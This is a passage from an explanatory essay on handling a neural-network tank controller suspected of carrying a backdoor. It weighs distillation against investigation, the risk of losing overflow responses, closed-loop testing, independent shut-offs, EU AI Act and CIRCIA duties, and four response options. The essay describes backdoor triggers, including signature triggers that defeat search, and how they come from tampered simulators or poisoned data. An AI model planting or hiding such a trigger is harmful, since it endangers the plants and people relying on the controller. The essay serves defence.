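The investigation may also fail. No feasible search would find a trigger based on a digital signature, and random queries could take months to find one made of ten ordinary readings. An operator who insists on finding the trigger before removing the backdoor could leave a backdoored controller running indefinitely.

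Cleaning a controller that never had a backdoor may also do little harm, a point Goldwasser and colleagues make by comparing cleaning to washing hands. On image classifiers, neural attention distillation lowered accuracy by less than three points on average.

A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on that cost. Acting first is worthwhile if

p · a · q · H > C

Replacing the controller before investigating is worthwhile if p × a × q × H exceeds C, the cost of the replacement, including any harm from mistakes it introduces. Here p is the probability that the controller has a backdoor, a is the chance that someone uses it before an investigation would have found it, q is the chance that the replacement behaves safely under the same attack, and H is the cost of an overflow. With invented values of 10% for p, 5% for a, 90% for q and $2 million for H, the product is $9,000, which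 pays for very little engineering time. If p is 50%, the product is $45,000. Nobody can measure p or a precisely, but a weak suspicion clearly justifies only a cheap replacement.

### What removal leaves in place

Replacing one controller does not remove the source of the backdoor. If the backdoor came from a tampered simulator, as in Rathbun and colleagues' attack, the next controller the operator trains in that simulator can acquire it too. The same applies to a poisoned dataset.

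Other plants may also be at risk. Suppose a supplier trained one controller and sold it to 40 plants. If one operator replaces its copy without telling anyone, the other 39 stay in service. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies, recommends that AI vendors disclose any indication that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The vendor may never get that indication if the operator who suspected a backdoor told no one.

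The attacker also keeps whatever access they had. If they could feed false readings to the original controller, they can feed them to the student, which may still overfill the tank, though probably more slowly.

Finally, an operator who has no trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't check whether the removal worked. An approximate trigger may be enough for this check, because the sequences that *PolicyCleanse* reconstructed made backdoored agents fail in much the same way as the true triggers did. A known trigger also allows a narrower repair, such as the run-time search in *Plan2Cleanse*, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

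### Replies to both arguments

Someone who favors acting first can reply that these objections concern what the operator does afterwards. Copying the original network to an isolated machine takes almost no effort, and the operator can investigate it there while something else controls the tank.

The other side can answer that the investigation may never happen. Once the plant is running normally, nobody has an urgent reason to pay for it, and the engineers who would do it are busy testing the student. This is a prediction about how organizations behave, and no documented cases from plants seem to confirm or refute it.

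The claim that detection may be impossible also does not hold for every controller. The tank's four readings are too few to hold a signature trigger, and random queries would find the tank's trigger box in a fraction of a second. An operator therefore has little reason to call a search hopeless without trying one, even though a failed search proves little.

If no test can find the trigger, testing cannot confirm that the student no longer responds to it. The best answer to this problem is to deploy a small model with verified command limits, but this does not justify deploying an ordinary neural student.

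The objections about sources, other plants and evidence are reasons to do more than remove the backdoor, not to leave a suspect controller in charge. A stronger objection to distillation is that C may be much larger for a controller than the image results suggest.

### Losing the overflow response

The student can lose an overflow response in the same way as the response to a pressure surge. Suppose the tank's original controller closes the valve completely when the level nears the rim, and one logged state in a million is of this kind, the same share as in the trigger box. A student that keeps the valve at 40% there adds 0.4² / 1,000,000 = 0.00000016 to the average squared error, while leaving out the backdoor adds 0.00000036. Losing the overflow response therefore increases the loss less than half as much as losing the backdoor.

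A random sample of 100,000 states has an 82% chance of containing neither an overflow state nor a triggered state. The operator would like a sample with an overflow state and no triggered state, but the chance of that is only 9%. Using the whole year's log doesn't help, because it contains about thirty of each. Overflow states also tend to occur close together in time, so if all thirty came from a single half-minute incident in March, a log that starts in April would have none.

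Experiments with robots show a similar loss. In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a general robot policy succeeded in every trial when a specialist policy took over for the critical phase of the task. When the researchers instead trained the general policy on ten of the specialist's recorded runs, it succeeded in only 18 of 30 trials. It had copied the specialist's jitter along with its useful corrections. Its own actions also took it into states outside the recorded runs, and the recordings may have contained few examples of how to recover from them. Ten runs are far less data than a year of the tank's log, so the 60% success rate can't be used as an estimate for the tank. But even a long log from a well-run plant contains few recoveries.

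Removing unusual data before distillation could make this worse. *COMPASS* (2025), which trains navigation policies for several types of robot, removed all failed runs from the distillation data. The researchers expected a better student, but the results improved only marginally. They suspect that the failed runs also contained useful corner cases, though they did not test this. A plant operator who deletes every unusual period from the log, hoping to remove a trigger, could also lose useful corner cases.

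Collecting states from the student's own runs may preserve more of the original controller's behavior. In *Distilling Policy Distillation*, students trained this way matched their teachers much better outside the usual states than students trained on the teacher's runs, and they reached the teacher's full performance in about a third as many steps. For a suspect controller, though, a closer match in unusual states could include the trigger region.

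The operator knows what an overflow looks like, even without knowing what the trigger looks like. They can therefore add 1,000 simulated high-level states to the 100,000 logged ones and label them with a closed valve, without consulting the suspect controller. A student that ignored these states would have an average loss of about 0.0016, sixteen times the loss from an error of one percentage point in every state, so training would very likely correct it.

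This protects only the responses that someone thinks to include. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in industrial data, and that operators' expertise is needed to supply this knowledge. The original controller may have learned useful responses in simulation that nobody at the plant knows about, and the operator would discover they were missing only when the plant needed them.

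### Testing the student as a new controller

The student has new weights and may act differently from the original controller in any state where nobody compared the two. An operator should therefore test it as a new controller, even if it matched the original in 999,999 of a million logged states.

Comparing commands on logged states is an open-loop test, because the student's command does not affect the next reading. In a closed-loop test, the student controls a simulated or real tank, so its mistakes affect later readings. Suppose the backdoor would overfill the tank in ten minutes by opening the valve 60 points too far. At constant outflow, a one-point error would overfill it in ten hours unless the student responded to the rising level. On the log, this would appear as a one-point error that looks harmless. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the student corrects the level in time.

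Normal operation tests that response very little, so most of the runs should start from an upset, such as a pressure surge, a blocked outlet, a stuck level sensor or a restart after a power failure. Whether a run passes should depend on the plant's written requirements, because the original controller's behavior is itself in doubt. If 30 randomly varied upsets produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 upsets without a failure.

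CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on test infrastructure, then moving to more realistic hardware-in-the-loop systems, where real control equipment runs against a simulated plant. The AI system should move into production for more tests only after sufficient testing on those systems. Before giving the student control of the valve, the operator could let it compute commands alongside the active controller for a few weeks, although this is again an open-loop test.

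All this removes much of the speed that made distillation attractive. The student takes an afternoon to train but perhaps weeks to test, and something else has to control the tank in the meantime. Switching to a conventional controller would remove the immediate danger without distillation, while keeping the suspect network would leave the danger in place until the student replaces it.

### What independent protection covers

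Many plants have protection that doesn't depend on the controller. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action, such as stopping a pump when a tank is full. A safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. For the tank, this could be a separate level switch that closes a separate shut-off valve when the tank is 90% full.

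If these parts are separate, they prevent an overflow whether the cause is a backdoor, a response the student has lost or a false reading. A shut-off that uses the same sensor signal the attacker falsifies offers no protection against that attack. Even a separate shut-off can't prevent damage below its limit. An attacker could wear out the valve by constantly opening and closing it, or spoil the product, without reaching 90%. A high-level switch also doesn't stop the tank from running dry.

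Engineers also design a safety system for an expected number of emergencies. Suppose the plant needs the system once in ten years, and the system fails one time in 100. The tank would then be expected to overflow once in 1,000 years. If an attacker can use the backdoor to push the tank to the limit every week, and each failure is independent, the expected rate rises to about once in two years. Each shutdown would also stop production, so staff might be tempted to disable the safety system.

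Good independent protection lowers the expected harm of leaving the controller in place for a few days, which makes it easier to investigate before replacing it. It protects the plant equally well against a faulty student, so an operator should check the protection before switching controllers.

### What the rules and guidance ask

The main rules and guidance combine monitoring, fallback plans and change control. None seems to require an operator to find a trigger before replacing a controller.

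The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners recommends both detection and a way to remove the AI system from control. For detection, operators should log the system's inputs and outputs, watch for manipulation attempts and include data poisoning in their threat models. For removal, they should have failsafe mechanisms that return the process to traditional automation or manual control, thresholds for using them, and an incident response plan that explains how to bypass or replace the AI system.

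The agencies also recommend keeping a known good state and restoring from a backup when necessary. This works if someone tampered with the controller after installation. If the network arrived with a backdoor, every backup of it has the backdoor too, and the last known good state may be the conventional controller it replaced.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. Article 15, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures for high-risk AI systems to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data or pre-trained components. This includes both detection and removal, but only "where appropriate", so a provider could argue that detection was not feasible and that replacing the network resolved the attack. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways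 to make a system robust.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and many plant controllers won't qualify. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This could include the controller of a tank in a waterworks, but not that of an identical tank in a paint factory. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the test in the Commission's draft guidelines as narrow, since a system has to meet several conditions at once.

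The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimization, and includes those whose failure would endanger health and safety. A waterworks controller that only saves pumping energy would probably fall outside the definition, but one that could flood an occupied building might fall within it.

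The same regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products covered by Annex I. A system already in service by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

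These transition rules could discourage operators from repairing a suspect controller. An operator who leaves a controller from 2026 unchanged may stay outside the Act, while one who replaces it with a student in 2028 may come under it, possibly as the provider of a new system. If the operator does become the new provider, the original provider would generally have to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. That could help an investigation, but the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

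Two industrial standards are also relevant, though a plant has to follow them only where a regulator or contract requires it. IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, covers how suppliers develop software securely, how updates are managed, and how a plant's network is divided into zones with controlled connections. These measures make it harder to falsify readings or swap a controller's software. They are less useful against a backdoor from training, because an integrity check confirms only that the installed file is the one the supplier shipped, and that file already contains the backdoor.

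IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires plants to assess hazards, validate safety functions before relying on them, and analyze the effects of a modification before making it. It mainly addresses the protection around the controller, so it requires neither detection nor removal of a backdoor in the controller's neural network. But if the hazard analysis assumed that the original controller would close the valve at a high level, replacing that controller with a student could invalidate the assumption. The operator would then have to revise the analysis, even if there had never been a backdoor.

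### Whether a suspicion must be reported

In the United States, most plants don't yet have a general duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) creates one, but the duty won't apply until a final rule takes effect. CISA sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, CISA encourages organizations outside the federal government to report voluntarily.

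An operator would then have 72 hours to report a covered incident after reasonably believing that it had occurred. According to National Law Review, the incident must actually jeopardize an information system or its information, and must also be substantial, for example because it seriously affects safety. An overflow with evidence of false sensor readings would probably meet this test, but a single odd command in the tank's log probably would not. It is less clear whether a confirmed backdoor that nobody has used would qualify, and the final wording may not resolve this.

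Some US companies already have other reporting duties. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defense contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours and that publicly traded companies have four days to file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The four-day period starts when the company decides that an incident is material, so an unconfirmed suspicion usually wouldn't start it.

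Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, a duty that depends on actual harm. Freshfields says an incident or malfunction is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes, such as serious harm to a person's health or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A suspected backdoor that has caused no harm is not one of them. Reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

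Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but Annex III systems are classified as high-risk only from December 2027, so its reporting duty probably has little effect on plant controllers before then. Latham & Watkins add that under the Commission's draft guidance, critical infrastructure that already reports under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights and would report other incidents under the sector's own rules. NIS2 covers significant incidents, including some that could cause severe disruption but have not yet. A backdoor in a running controller might qualify if confirmed, but the case is weaker if it is only suspected.

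Article 26(5) of the AI Act has a lower threshold. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide*, a deployer (the organization using the system) must notify the provider and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use, if it has reason to consider that a high-risk system poses a risk to health or safety. From December 2027, a well-founded suspicion about a high-risk controller could therefore require a report before anyone has found a trigger. An operator who quietly installed a student instead of reporting would probably breach this duty.

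### Comparing four responses

An operator who suspects a backdoor has four main options. The ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence above, because no study has compared them in a plant.

| Response | Hazard now | Knowledge gained | Validation work | Risk of recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to conventional control | Falls as soon as the plant switches | None unless the operator also examines the network | Low if the old controller is still maintained | Low until someone trains a new network from the same source |
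| Retrain from a trusted source | Unchanged until the new controller is ready | Some, because the new controller allows a comparison | High | Low if the simulator, data and starting weights are all clean |
| Distill and discard the original | Unchanged until the student passes its tests, then probably much lower | Almost none | High, especially for upsets | High, because nobody has examined the source |
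| Distill and keep the original isolated | The same as when discarding it | High if an investigation follows | High, plus the investigation | Lower if the investigation finds the source |

Discarding the original network saves a little storage and removes the risk that someone reinstalls it by mistake, but the operator loses the main evidence. Discarding it may also cause legal trouble after a reported incident. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, operators would have to keep records related to the incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026), and those records could well include a backdoored network.

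The tank's operator should first check the independent high-level shut-off and then return to conventional control. With four readings and one valve to handle, a simple proportional rule can probably hold the level well enough, even if it uses more energy or reacts more slowly than the network. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, so the staff may need some practice before the switch.

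The operator can then copy the network, the plant log, the simulator and any training data to an isolated machine. Without controlling the valve, a student trained there can help the operator find the trigger box and its edges. Each of the other 39 plants could then test its own controller with a single query inside the box, and the supplier would have a specific fault to trace.

If the search finds nothing, the operator has ruled out only fairly simple triggers. The conventional controller can stay in service while the operator decides whether a neural one is worth having. If it is, retraining from a trusted source is better than distillation because it copies nothing from the suspect network. But *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* notes that developing an effective policy is often beyond the means of smaller organizations. For them, distilling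 the original and keeping it isolated may be the only affordable way to have a neural controller.

For processes with no conventional controller to return to, the operator could put a simple limiter between the suspect network and the valve, so that the valve never opens beyond 60% while an independent sensor shows a level above 30%. The backdoor would still be present, but an attacker could do much less with it while the student was being tested.
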